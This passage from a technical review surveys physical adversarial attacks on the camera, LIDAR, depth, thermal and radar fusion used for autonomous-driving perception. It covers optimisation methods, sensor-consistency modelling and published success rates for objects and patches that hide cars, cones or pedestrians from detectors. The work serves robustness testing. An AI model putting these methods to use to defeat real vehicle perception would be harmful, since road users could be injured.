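In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shahriar, Barat and colleagues delayed camera or LIDAR recordings by one to five whole frames. They tested the detector MVXNet and the tracking system MMF-JDT on KITTI, where the LIDAR records about 10 frames per second. The tracking score, multiple object tracking accuracy, has a maximum of 1 and falls when the system misses objects, reports false ones or confuses their identities.

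| Delayed sensor | Delay | Car detection (mAP) | Car tracking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | — | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Camera | 1 frame | 0.841 | 0.724 |
| Camera | 3 frames | 0.840 | 0.221 |
| LIDAR | 1 frame | 0.097 | 0.809 |
| LIDAR | 3 frames | 0.019 | 0.813 |
| Both | 1 frame | 0.097 | 0.819 |
| Both | 3 frames | 0.019 | 0.813 |

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that detection depends mainly on the LIDAR and tracking on the camera. However, the detection scores are weak evidence about misalignment, because delaying both sensors by one frame keeps them in step with each other but gives a score as low as delaying only the LIDAR. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from comparing outdated boxes with current ground truth. The tracking scores are better evidence, because accuracy collapses when only the camera is three frames late and recovers when the LIDAR is equally late.

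The results for BEVFusion are harder to interpret. A one-frame LIDAR delay reduced its precision for cars from 0.888 to 0.305, but longer delays of up to five frames did not reduce it further, even though objects should have moved farther in that time.

One KITTI frame lasts about 0.1 seconds, twice the offset in the worked example. The study therefore shows that large delays can be serious, but it doesn't measure the ordinary error within one sweep. Measuring that error would take a simulator, because a recording can't produce delays of a fraction of a frame.

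### Errors in calibration

Small calibration errors also shift LIDAR points in the image. An angle error of $\delta$ radians moves points near the centre by about $f\delta$ pixels at any distance, while a sideways position error $e$ moves them by $fe/Z$ pixels. The table compares both shifts with the one caused by the timing error above. Percentages are relative to the width of a 1-metre object.

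| Error | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s offset, 5 m/s sideways | 25 px (25%) | 12.5 px (25%) | 6.3 px (25%) |
| 0.5° in sensor angle | 8.7 px (9%) | 8.7 px (17%) | 8.7 px (35%) |
| 2 cm in sensor position | 2 px (2%) | 1 px (2%) | 0.5 px (2%) |

An angle error affects distant objects most, because they are small in the image. It matters less in a late-fusion system, where it only shifts the two detectors' boxes slightly relative to each other.

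A tester can tell timing errors from calibration errors by projecting the point cloud onto the camera image. In a recording from a parked car with nothing moving in view, timing has no effect, so any steady mismatch comes from calibration. The angle between the sensors is probably wrong if the mismatch is the same number of pixels at all distances, and their relative position is probably wrong if it shrinks with distance. A mismatch that appears only with movement, grows with speed and switches sides when the direction of travel reverses points to timing.

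Neither of the two main camera-LIDAR studies samples calibration errors. Cao and colleagues use a single calibration matrix, obtained by measuring the sensors' relative positions, and Tu and colleagues use the calibration supplied with each recorded image.

Adding calibration error takes some care. If the renderer and the detector both use the same altered matrix, pixels and points still match perfectly, as they would on a car with its camera mounted slightly differently. The renderer should use the altered camera position, while the detector keeps the original calibration:

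$$\text{renderer: } K\big(R_\delta(Rp+t)+e\big), \qquad \text{detector: } K(Rp+t)$$

$R_\delta$ is a small random rotation and $e$ is a small random shift. For a rotation alone, the tester can warp the whole recorded picture with the homography $H = K R_\delta K^{-1}$, because turning a camera about its own centre doesn't reveal hidden surfaces. For small sideways or vertical turns, shifting the whole picture is a reasonable approximation. Changing the camera's position is harder to apply to a recording, because it reveals surfaces that were hidden in the original view.

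### What happens to the laser beam

Most ray casters treat a beam as an infinitely thin line that stops at the first surface and returns an exact distance. The next table lists some ways real beams differ, with a check for each effect and a possible way to sample it.

| Effect | What the real LIDAR may record | How to check | How to sample it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return strength | Stronger or weaker echoes, depending on material and angle | Compare echoes from the real and simulated object | Vary the strength within the measured range |
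| Transparency | Points on whatever lies behind the surface | Look for points beyond the object | Let some beams pass through |
| Mirror-like surface | No point, or one at a false distance | Look for gaps and misplaced points as the sensor moves | Trace the reflected beam |
| Beam width | Two echoes, or a distance between two surfaces, at an edge | Look for stray points behind the edges | Cast several rays per beam |
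| Missing returns | Gaps in the scan lines | Compare the number of points with the simulation | Remove points at the measured rate |
| Range noise | Slightly different distances in repeated scans | Scan a flat board repeatedly | Add a random error along each beam |

A mirror can produce a point where nothing exists. If a beam hits a mirror 10 metres away and then a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the echo's delay corresponds to 15 metres, so the sensor records a point at that distance in the beam's original direction, behind the mirror. Beam width matters mostly at edges. A beam that widens by 3 millimetres per metre is about 3 centimetres wide at 10 metres, so it can hit both a thin object and the wall behind it.

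Range noise and missing returns are easy to add to EOT, and *Agent-OBJ* already includes range noise. Transparent and mirror-like surfaces require a model of the material. Tu and colleagues leave out transparency, reflective materials and shadows because each would need much more elaborate rendering. Their detector also uses only the coordinates of LIDAR points, not the return strength.

Cao and colleagues attack detectors that use return strength, and their method can calculate the average, minimum and maximum strength in each grid cell. But they don't sample different materials, missing returns or range noise.

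Cheng and colleagues set every return strength to zero to isolate the effect of shape. They argue that strengths vary so much between sensors that detectors trained on different datasets may learn inconsistent patterns. Using zeros makes shapes easier to compare, but it may cause extra mistakes in a detector trained with real strengths. Testing an ordinary object with the same setting would show how many.

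Return strength can considerably affect detection. In simulations for *OBJVanish*, Li and colleagues changed the strength of echoes from pedestrians who carried nothing. The average detection rate across six LIDAR detectors and three scenes fell from 87% to 72%. Combining pedestrians with objects such as boxes and umbrellas lowered it to 26%. Shape therefore had a larger effect, but a test that ignores return strength could still miss a real weakness.

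Noise can make an attack look stronger than it is. Cheng and colleagues placed objects on a simulated car's roof and tested PointPillars, a LIDAR detector, in four driving scenarios. They repeated the tests with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, presumably in metres, which is large for objects about a metre wide. The table shows precision averaged over the four scenarios.

| Object on the roof | Without noise | With noise |
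|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.660 |
| Plain sphere | 0.505 | 0.363 |
| Adversarial object | 0.343 | 0.210 |

Noise lowered precision by 0.133 with the adversarial object and by about as much with the plain sphere, so the adversarial object's advantage over the sphere stayed at roughly 0.16. Without the sphere for comparison, a tester might conclude that noise helped the adversarial object. Oddly, the car without an object scored higher with noise, which Cheng and colleagues don't explain.

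### Shapes that real beams can pick up

Even a perfect beam can miss the details that make a shape adversarial, which *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the gaps between beams. The optimisation adjusts the corners of a mesh, but most beams hit the faces between them. On a jagged surface, a beam that lands slightly to one side may measure a quite different distance. AE-Morpher identifies the corners that matter most to the attack and rebuilds the object with flat faces around them, so that small shifts change the readings less.

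The experiment started with 200 objects for each of two detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. Every object had hidden a car at 15 metres in the original digital test, but in a driving simulator only 46% still worked against PointPillars and 58% against PointRCNN. Rebuilding the objects raised these rates to 84% and 80%. At 16 metres, however, the rebuilt objects' rates were only 41% and 50.5%, so the improvement depended largely on the distance.

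Zhu and colleagues note that EOT was designed for images and may make it harder for the optimisation to converge on a LIDAR object. But they compare their rebuilt objects with the originals, not with versions optimised with EOT for small movements. A tester could also combine the two methods by randomly shifting the object by less than one beam spacing during the optimisation, so that the beams hit different parts of each face.

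Zhu and colleagues then tested full-size objects on two real cars, using a 16-beam LIDAR and the PointPillars detector. At night, they moved the LIDAR slowly towards a car from about 12 metres away, and the attack succeeded 71.4% of the time. With plain cardboard in the same place, the detector always found the car. In daylight, with another car and the object on the boot lid, the success rate was 80.8% between 12 and 3 metres. They suggest that the taller layers of the daytime object may have helped, but the test also used a different car and put the object in a different position.

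They suggest several reasons the attack did worse on real cars than in simulation. They couldn't always attach the object in the best place, the surroundings were more complex and included moving traffic, and the real LIDAR had 16 beams while the simulated one had 64. If the real beams were 2 degrees apart, their scan lines would be 42 centimetres apart at 12 metres. A layer 14 centimetres high, as in the night-time test, would then fall between two lines about two thirds of the time.

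The physical test for *OBJVanish* used a denser sensor, a 128-beam LIDAR on a car parked at a test site. Five people walked in front of the car, one of them carrying an object chosen by the attack. Li and colleagues tried ten poses and six detectors, which they had first fine-tuned on about 5,000 real LIDAR frames.

| LIDAR and movement | Average attack success | Range across detectors |
|---|---|---|
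| 128 beams, walking towards the car | 86.5% | 81.6% to 90.6% |
| 64 beams, walking towards the car | 89.0% | 85.2% to 95.0% |
| 32 beams, walking towards the car | 93.6% | 90.6% to 96.2% |
| 128 beams, walking across | 78.8% | 72.0% to 83.2% |

Cloud and sunshine made almost no difference on average. The results don't include a comparable miss rate for people carrying nothing, so readers can't tell how much of the success came from the objects.

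Fewer beams helped this attack, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that fewer beams weakened theirs. Both effects are plausible because a sparse sensor gives the detector less evidence of a person but also captures less detail of an adversarial shape. A tester should therefore use the beam pattern of the sensor under test, or sample several patterns if the result is meant to apply to other sensors too.

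Cheng and colleagues also put a 3D-printed object on a small car in front of a real LIDAR, but only as a demonstration, and they give no success rate. None of these three tests evaluated a camera-LIDAR system, and in the two larger ones the LIDAR moved slowly or not at all. The tests are evidence that some adversarial shapes work with real laser beams, but they can't show whether an attack on both sensors would survive the timing and calibration errors of a moving car.

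## Depth cameras, infrared cameras and radar

Some perception systems pair a colour camera with a depth camera, a thermal infrared camera or a radar instead of a LIDAR. EOT still has to ensure that one physical scene could produce both readings. But these sensors measure different properties of the scene, so the same change to the colour image requires a different change in the second reading for each sensor.

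| Physical change | Depth camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moves twice as far away | Half as wide, with depth values doubled | Half as wide, at nearly the same apparent temperature | Twice the distance and a much weaker echo |
| Object turns | Narrower, with depth sloping across it | Narrower, and new sides may be warmer or cooler | The echo may change sharply |
| Daylight dims | Little change if the sensor supplies its own light | No immediate change, but sunlit surfaces cool | No change |
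| Different ink | Usually little change | Little change, except in sunshine | Almost no change |
| Noise or blur in the colour camera | No change | No change | No change |

As with LIDAR, a tester can apply most colour changes and all camera noise to the picture alone, but must calculate the effects of changes in position and angle separately for each sensor.

### Colour plus depth

A depth camera records how far away the surface is at each pixel. Its image shows an object's outline and position, as a colour image does, and also the shape of the surface. If both cameras are in exactly the same place, rolling them together about their line of sight rotates both images by the same angle and leaves the depth values unchanged. Scaling usually requires new depth values, just as it requires new LIDAR distances.

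Liu and colleagues point out that a simulator can put the two cameras in exactly the same spot, which is very difficult with real sensors. Real cameras usually sit side by side, so their images are offset by an amount that depends on distance, as with a camera and a LIDAR. A test has to include this offset.

Some systems estimate depth from the colour picture with a neural network instead of measuring it, so a tester should also check which method the system uses. Zheng (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, optimised vehicle textures against such networks, sampling ordinary image changes that included rotations of up to 20 degrees and scaling by factors of 0.25 to 1.25. Printed textures on model vehicles caused depth errors of more than 10 metres. With only one sensor, there are no separate readings to keep consistent, but the estimated depth also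 provides no independent check on the colours.

### Armory's depth bound

Armory is a test platform built for a US defence research programme. Its documentation page *Scenarios* describes scenes from the CARLA simulator in which a green screen marks the area the attacker may use. In the colour-plus-depth test, the attack changes the colours and depth values inside that area, and a setting limits how many metres the depth can change. The table gives scores from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* for the stronger of two attacks, with no defence in place.

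| Test | Images | Depth bound | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, colour | 20 | — | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Street, colour and depth | 20 | 3 m | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Overhead development set, colour | 20 | — | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Overhead development set, colour and depth | 20 | 3 m | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Overhead test set, colour | 15 | — | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Overhead test set, colour and depth | 15 | 0.03 m | 0.58 | 0.19 |

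In the street test, the detector with depth scored higher than the colour detector both before and after the attack, but its score fell by almost as much (0.40 against 0.41). False detections probably account for much of the loss. The patch raised them from 4 to 43 per image for the colour detector and from 1 to 23 for the detector with depth, which still found 75% of the real objects. The weaker attack lowered each score by less than 0.1, so the choice of attack affected the loss far more than the extra sensor did.

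A flat printed patch couldn't produce most of the depth changes that a 3-metre bound allows. If someone sticks it to a wall, the depth stays practically the same. A flat board in front of the wall does change the depth, but only in a simple pattern. Every point $P$ on a flat surface satisfies $n \cdot P = h$, where $n$ is the direction the surface faces and $h$ is a constant. A pixel $(u, v)$ with depth $Z$ shows the point $P = Z K^{-1}(u, v, 1)^\top$, where $K$ is the camera matrix, so

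$$\frac{1}{Z} = \frac{1}{h}\, n^\top K^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \alpha u + \beta v + \gamma$$

The three numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine the depth at every pixel of a flat patch. An attack that can choose each depth value separately has 10,000 free numbers in a 100 by 100 pixel patch. A tester can fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the attacked depth values, and a poor fit means that a flat patch could not have produced them.

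A more elaborate object could match any depth pattern from one viewpoint, with a separate small tile at the right distance for each pixel. But the pattern would break up when the camera moved. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sees tiles at 7 and 13 metres in neighbouring pixels. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, the tiles shift by 71 and 38 pixels, which leaves a gap of about 33 pixels between them. Sampling several viewpoints of one fixed shape would reveal this gap.

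A bound of 0.03 metres is much closer to what a real object could reproduce. Tiles at 9.97 and 10.03 metres would separate by only 0.3 pixels after the same movement, so a shallow moulded relief could preserve the pattern, though a flat patch could not. Small steps in depth can also create steep slopes. At 10 metres each pixel covers 1 centimetre, so a 6-centimetre step between neighbouring pixels is a slope of about 80 degrees. This matters for systems that convert depth into surface directions before classifying an object.

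The overhead scores don't isolate the effect of the tighter bound, because the two tests used different images and the test with the 0.03-metre bound also used a depth learning rate 50 times smaller. The tables also omit the most realistic case for a printed patch, in which the attack changes the colours but the depth stays that of a flat surface. A tester could check that case by setting the depth bound to zero.

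Armory calls the patch's transformation "input-dependent". The green screen in each image sets the patch's size and shape, and stored lighting data help it blend in as a printed patch would. The published attack settings give learning rates, numbers of steps and the depth bound, but no random ranges for viewpoint, lighting or noise. The scores are therefore best read as results for fixed views, not as evidence of the robustness that EOT aims for. Armory's video tests come closer to testing that robustness, because one texture must work in every frame as the camera moves, but the documentation includes depth only in the object-detection test.

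### When the colours fail and the depth doesn't

Cornelius and colleagues suggested in 2019 that depth might offer some protection if an object has a distinctive shape. In the CARLA driving simulator, an off-the-shelf detector found a stop sign from the depth image alone. Recolouring the sign wouldn't affect that image, so an attacker would also have to change the sign's shape.

This helps only if the system gives the depth enough weight when the colours are misleading. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) found that an attack on the colours alone could still defeat a system that classifies objects from colour and measured depth. They left the depth unaltered because changing it would mean building physical shapes, which they considered difficult and costly.

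To find the cause, they compared the layers within each network. The colour network's layers differed more from one another than the depth network's did, which they took as a sign that its decision rule was more complicated and had more gaps for an attacker to exploit. This explanation is a conjecture, since similarity between layers is only indirect evidence about robustness.

Zheng and colleagues also optimised a separate patch for each image and left out random transformations, so that the defender faced the worst case. The finding is good evidence that adding depth doesn't guarantee protection, but much weaker evidence about whether a single printed patch would keep working as the camera moved.

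### Visible light plus thermal infrared

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which depends mainly on their temperature. For modest temperature differences, the apparent temperature is roughly

$$T_{app} \approx \varepsilon T_s + (1 - \varepsilon) T_e$$

where $T_s$ is the temperature of the surface, $T_e$ is that of its surroundings, and the emissivity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the surface radiates, from 0 to 1. Most inks and fabrics have similar, high emissivities. Suppose someone's clothing is at 30 °C, the surroundings are at 20 °C, and a printed pattern raises the emissivity from 0.92 to 0.94. The apparent temperature rises only from 29.2 to 29.4 °C. An insulating layer with an outer surface at 23 °C and an emissivity of 0.93 would appear to be at 22.8 °C, a drop of more than 6 degrees.

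Printed colour can affect a thermal image indirectly, because dark ink warms faster in sunshine. A tester who brightens the visible-light picture to simulate the sun coming out can leave the thermal image unchanged for that moment, but not for the following minutes, as the ink warms.

The visible and thermal cameras share the outline of anything that differs from its background in both colour and temperature. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, therefore optimised a patch's shape instead of its pattern, using a white insulating material. They inserted it into a visible image and an infrared image of the same pedestrian:

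$$x'_{vis} = x_{vis} \odot (1 - M) + \hat{x}_{vis} \odot M, \qquad x'_{inf} = x_{inf} \odot (1 - M) + \hat{x}_{inf} \odot M$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\hat{x}_{vis}$ and $\hat{x}_{inf}$ are what the two cameras record from the material. Both images use the same $M$, so any change to the patch's outline appears in both.

The search treats the two detectors as black boxes and uses only their confidence scores. For each detector, it measures how far the patch has brought the confidence down towards the detection threshold $\tau$:

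$$p = \frac{s_0 - s}{s_0 - \tau}$$

Here $s_0$ is the confidence without the patch and $s$ is the confidence with it. The search scores each outline by $e^{\lambda \min(p_{vis},\, p_{inf})}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the visible detector's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the infrared detector's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The attack is 75% of the way to fooling the visible detector and 33% of the way for the infrared one, and the score uses the smaller value, 33%.

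Cao and colleagues instead minimised the sum of the camera and LIDAR confidences. That sum can improve because one detector's confidence keeps dropping after it has missed the object, even while the other detector still finds it. Using the minimum avoids this. Wei and colleagues add the exponential because the attack gets harder as it progresses, but it has no effect in a search that only compares candidates, because it never changes which one scores higher.

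The attack succeeded 73.33% of the time against the YOLOv3 detector and 69.17% of the time against Faster R-CNN. Wei and colleagues also tested physical patches at various angles and distances, with people in different postures. But the objective scores one pair of images and doesn't average over viewpoints. The shared mask also requires the two pictures to line up pixel for pixel. If the cameras sit side by side, a tester has to project the patch into each picture separately.

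The transformation distribution should also include air temperature. If the air, the clothing and the patch are all at 30 °C, the patch almost disappears from the thermal image, even if it is clearly visible in the colour image.

*Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists a 2026 physical attack on object detectors that researchers tested on LLVIP and FLIR, two image collections that include thermal pictures. The survey classes the attack as white-box, unlike the 2023 patch, but doesn't specify whether one object had to fool both kinds of camera.

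### Camera plus radar

A car radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and relative speed of whatever reflects them. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radars, the waves are about 4 millimetres long. An object's material, shape and angle strongly affect how it reflects these waves, but ordinary ink has almost no effect. The camera and radar readings therefore both depend on the object's position, size and orientation.

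Moving or turning an object changes its radar echo far more than its camera image. For a small object, the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance makes it 16 times weaker. Angle can matter even more, because smooth metal reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light. If the flat rear door of a lorry 20 metres away turns by 5 degrees, the reflected beam turns by 10 degrees and its centre misses the radar by about 3.5 metres. In the camera image, the door looks less than 1% narrower. A test may therefore need to sample angles much more finely for the radar than for the camera.

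In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fusion systems by disturbing one sensor at a time. They applied eight changes to the camera image, including several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens. For the radar, they falsified distances, added false points or removed real ones. The table shows mean average precision for the two systems that detect objects.

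| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| None (camera tests) | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Strongest Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 |
| Strongest vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| None (radar tests) | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| False points added, equal to 50% of the originals | 0.372 | 0.537 |

The undisturbed scores differ between the camera tests and the radar tests, so it's safer to compare the drops within each set. The strongest blurs lowered each detector's score by about a quarter, while the radar disturbances lowered it by at most 8%.

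The other three systems estimate depth. Even the weakest vertical motion blur raised the average error by 251% in the worst-affected system and by 104% in another. Removing 70% of the radar points raised the average error by at most about 4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to designs that rely on the detailed camera image and filter the sparse radar data. Many detectors first look for objects in the image, then keep only the radar points that match them.

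The study can't show how much more fragile the camera side is, because a strong blur and a large loss of radar points aren't comparable in severity. But it is convincing evidence that these systems make little use of the radar, since their performance barely drops when most of the radar points are lost.

These tests change only one sensor's data, but they don't violate cross-sensor consistency, because dirt on a lens can blur the camera image without affecting the radar, and interference can add radar points without changing the image. However, the disturbances weren't optimised against a particular system, and they don't represent an adversarial object, which would have to change both sensors' readings.

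### One object for three sensors

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether one type of object could hide a car from a camera, a LIDAR and a radar at once. A single description $p$ of the objects, covering their position, size, angle and colours, goes into three simulations. For a late-fusion system, and leaving out terms that limit the number and size of the objects, the objective is roughly

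$$\min_p \sum_k \Big[ M_c\big(T_c(p + \delta_k, s_k)\big) + M_l\big(T_l(p + \delta_k, s_k)\big) + M_r\big(T_r(p + \delta_k, s_k)\big) \Big]$$

Here $s_k$ is a simulated driving condition, such as the distance to the car, and $\delta_k$ is a small random error in the objects' position and angle. Each $T$ simulates one sensor's reading, and each $M$ is the matching detector's confidence that the car is there. This is EOT in which each draw produces three consistent sensor readings. The radar simulation divides surfaces into small triangles and adds up their reflections.

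Before running the attack, Zhu and colleagues measured how much each property could change each detector's confidence, using 100 scenes from KITTI.

| Property | Camera | LIDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Size | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Angle | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Colour | high, not measured | none | none |

Position strongly affects all three detectors, so consistency matters most for this property. The camera's 0.94 also partly reflects colour, because the colours were optimised again for each position.

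In the road test, a car with all three sensors drove towards a target car in two chosen scenes, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The target counted as detected if any one of the three detectors found it, which is the hardest rule for an attacker.

| | Camera | LIDAR | Radar | Any sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected without the objects (343 frames) | 99% | 97% | 100% | — |
| Detected with the objects (351 frames) | 7% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

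The attack success rate was therefore 90%. A comparison on KITTI suggests that the objects did more than block the view. The full method succeeded in 94% of cases, but in only 1% when the objects were placed at random and the search optimised just their other properties. KITTI has no radar recordings, so this comparison used simulated radar signals.

The same comparison included an earlier type of 3D-printed roof object, designed to fool only a camera and a LIDAR. It cut the camera's detection rate to 1% and the LIDAR's to 51%, but the radar still found every car, so the attack never succeeded.

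The road result shows that a three-sensor attack can work outside a simulation, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Zhu and colleagues had full knowledge of the detectors and optimised the objects for each chosen scene. Their radar detector used only the strength of the echo at each distance, so a test of a system that uses the radar's speed measurements would have to give the object a consistent speed as well. They didn't repeat the road test with objects optimised without random placement errors, so it is unknown how much including those errors helped.

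They also estimated how much each fusion system depends on each sensor by changing the objects' colours, angle and position separately. Among the camera-radar systems, the camera accounted for 77% of the effect in CRFNet, 31% in LFusion and 1% in RRPN, which uses the radar to decide where to look for objects. These shares are approximate because turning an object also slightly changes how it looks to the camera, but they show that the camera dependence Zhou and colleagues found is specific to certain designs. A tester can run the same check first to find out which sensor's simulation needs to be the most accurate.

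## What attacks on camera-LIDAR systems achieve, and which defences help

Published success rates for attacks on camera-LIDAR detectors range from about 10% to 100%, partly because studies define success differently. Suppose an adversarial object appears in 100 frames. The camera detector misses it in 60, the LIDAR detector misses it in 50, and both miss it in 30. The success rate is 30% if both detectors have to miss the object, but 80% if one miss is enough. The studies also differ in how many scenes a single adversarial object has to fool the detector in, and in how often the system misses an ordinary object.

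### Hiding a cone from both detectors

Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. For each type of object, they chose 100 recorded KITTI scenes in which the system always detected the ordinary version. They inserted an adversarial version 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. Across four pairings of camera and LIDAR detectors, the attack succeeded in every scene with cones and benches, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with child-sized toy cars.

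Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so most of the effect came from the optimisation. The attack still succeeded in 76% of scenes when the cone's corners could move by only half a centimetre along each axis. But these tests simulated the object in both recordings, much as the optimisation had, so they couldn't reveal errors in the simulation. Three further tests went beyond these simulations.

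| Test | Real sensors | Ordinary object | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube on a road | LIDAR | Found in 84 of 99 frames | Found in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, newer LIDAR detector | Camera and LIDAR | Found at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Miniature cone, older LIDAR detector | Camera and LIDAR | Found at 16 of 20 positions | Missed at 17 of 20 positions |
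| Cone in a driving simulator | None | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The road test used a 75-centimetre cube and an older LIDAR detector, with no camera, so it does not show that the attack works against both sensors. Its 108 frames came from driving around a single cube, and many were nearly identical, so they are much weaker evidence than 108 separate trials.

The miniature test used both sensors. Cao and colleagues printed a cone at about one seventh of full size, placed it on a paper road, and scaled up the point clouds. All 20 positions lay within a square that would be 40 centimetres wide at full size, about 3 metres from the sensors. They chose this area because the system detected the ordinary cone best there. With only 20 positions, 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The 17 successes against the older LIDAR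 detector partly measure transfer, because the team designed the cone to fool the newer one.

In the simulator, Baidu's Apollo system drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road, and both detectors missed the cone in every frame. The runs are convincing evidence about that cone on that road, but because they differed only slightly in timing and path, they provide little evidence about other roads.

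### Comparing the image and LIDAR branches

Cao and colleagues didn't test systems that merge sensor data inside a neural network. Tu and colleagues attacked one such detector, MMF, which processes the image and the point cloud in separate branches, then combines their features. Each of their rooftop objects had to work on every vehicle in a dataset.

In this evaluation, an attack succeeds if the detector misses the car or reports a false object elsewhere. A car counts as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the true box with a score above 0.7. A slightly misplaced box can therefore count as a missed car, even if a real vehicle would still brake for it.

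To compare the branches, they blocked the gradient from one of them but still rendered the object for both sensors, so every result is for an object that could physically exist. The table gives success rates on KITTI and on XENITH, the team's larger dataset.

| Detector | Branch targeted | KITTI, either error | XENITH, car missed | XENITH, false object | XENITH, either error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
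| Camera and LIDAR | None (random object) | 7.6% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Camera and LIDAR | LIDAR | 10.1% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| Camera and LIDAR | Image | 28.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% | 49.6% |
| Camera and LIDAR | Both | 34.7% | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% |
| LIDAR only | LIDAR | 33.2% | 23.8% | 10.7% | 32.6% |

On XENITH, targeting the image branch alone worked as well as targeting both the image and LIDAR branches. Targeting the LIDAR branch alone was only 6 percentage points better than using a random object. The LIDAR branch mattered more on KITTI, where including it raised the success rate from 28.4% to 34.7%.

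These results don't show that a sticker would be enough, because the optimisation also changes the image-targeted object's shape, and the LIDAR records a solid object up to 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. A test of a camera-only attack would have to leave the point cloud unchanged.

The objects were also less effective outside the dataset they were optimised on. An object optimised on KITTI succeeded in 16.9% of cases on XENITH, about a third of the rate for one made for XENITH. An object optimised on XENITH succeeded in 18.2% of cases on KITTI, about half the rate for one made for KITTI.

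### Why false objects appear far away

Some of the false detections were far behind the adversarial object. A camera pixel contains no depth measurement, so when the network projects image features into 3D, the same features can be assigned to LIDAR points anywhere along a line of sight. Tu and colleagues found that strong image features from the adversarial object dominated the fused data in these distant regions.

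Suppose the object is 10 metres away and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. Each image feature is computed from a neighbourhood of pixels, so the object might affect features up to 5 pixels outside its outline. Those 5 pixels span 5 centimetres at the object's distance, but 30 centimetres at 60 metres. A LIDAR beam can therefore pass beside the object, hit a wall 60 metres away, and return a point that is matched with image features the object has affected.

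Tu and colleagues give timing errors between the sensors as a second cause. The sensors' positions can be a third, because a LIDAR mounted above the camera may reach surfaces that the object hides from the camera.

### Patches that change only the camera image

An attacker may need only a printed patch if the image branch is the weak point. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this on six camera-LIDAR detectors in *Fusion Is Not Enough*. A thin patch hardly affects the LIDAR, so they did not need to change the recorded point clouds. They optimised each patch over many recorded frames, using the correct perspective for each frame and random colour changes.

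One patch measured 2 by 2.5 metres and lay on the road, 7 metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. The other was 1 metre square and covered about a ninth of the back of a vehicle. The team optimised each patch on the first half of a recorded scene and tested it on the second half. In the table, the road-patch columns give mean average precision for the whole scene, and the vehicle-patch columns give the detector's average confidence in the patched vehicle.

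| Detector | No road patch | Road patch | No vehicle patch | Vehicle patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

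The widely quoted fall from 0.824 to 0.353 comes from one detector in one scene. The road patch had almost no effect on four of the six fusion detectors. The vehicle patch was more dangerous, because it brought the average confidence of all six below the detection threshold of 0.3.

Distance limited both attacks. In a separate test on BEVFusion-PKU, a larger road patch lowered precision by 59% at 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres and 0.3% at 10 metres. Such a patch might affect a car waiting at a junction, but a fast-approaching car would probably come within range too late for the patch to matter much. At 15 metres, a 1-metre vehicle patch still lowered DeepInteraction's confidence by 78%, while a half-metre patch lowered it by only 4%.

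For a physical test, three people stood where pedestrians had stood in a recorded scene. The team photographed them with a phone, substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 frames, and kept the original LIDAR data. BEVFusion-PKU's average confidence in the pedestrians was 0.673 with the original images, 0.672 with the new photographs, and 0.217 with a printed patch on the road. The first two scores suggest that any mismatch between the photographs and the LIDAR data had little effect on confidence. However, the test didn't use live LIDAR or a moving car.

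### How a model that relies on LIDAR can fail through its camera

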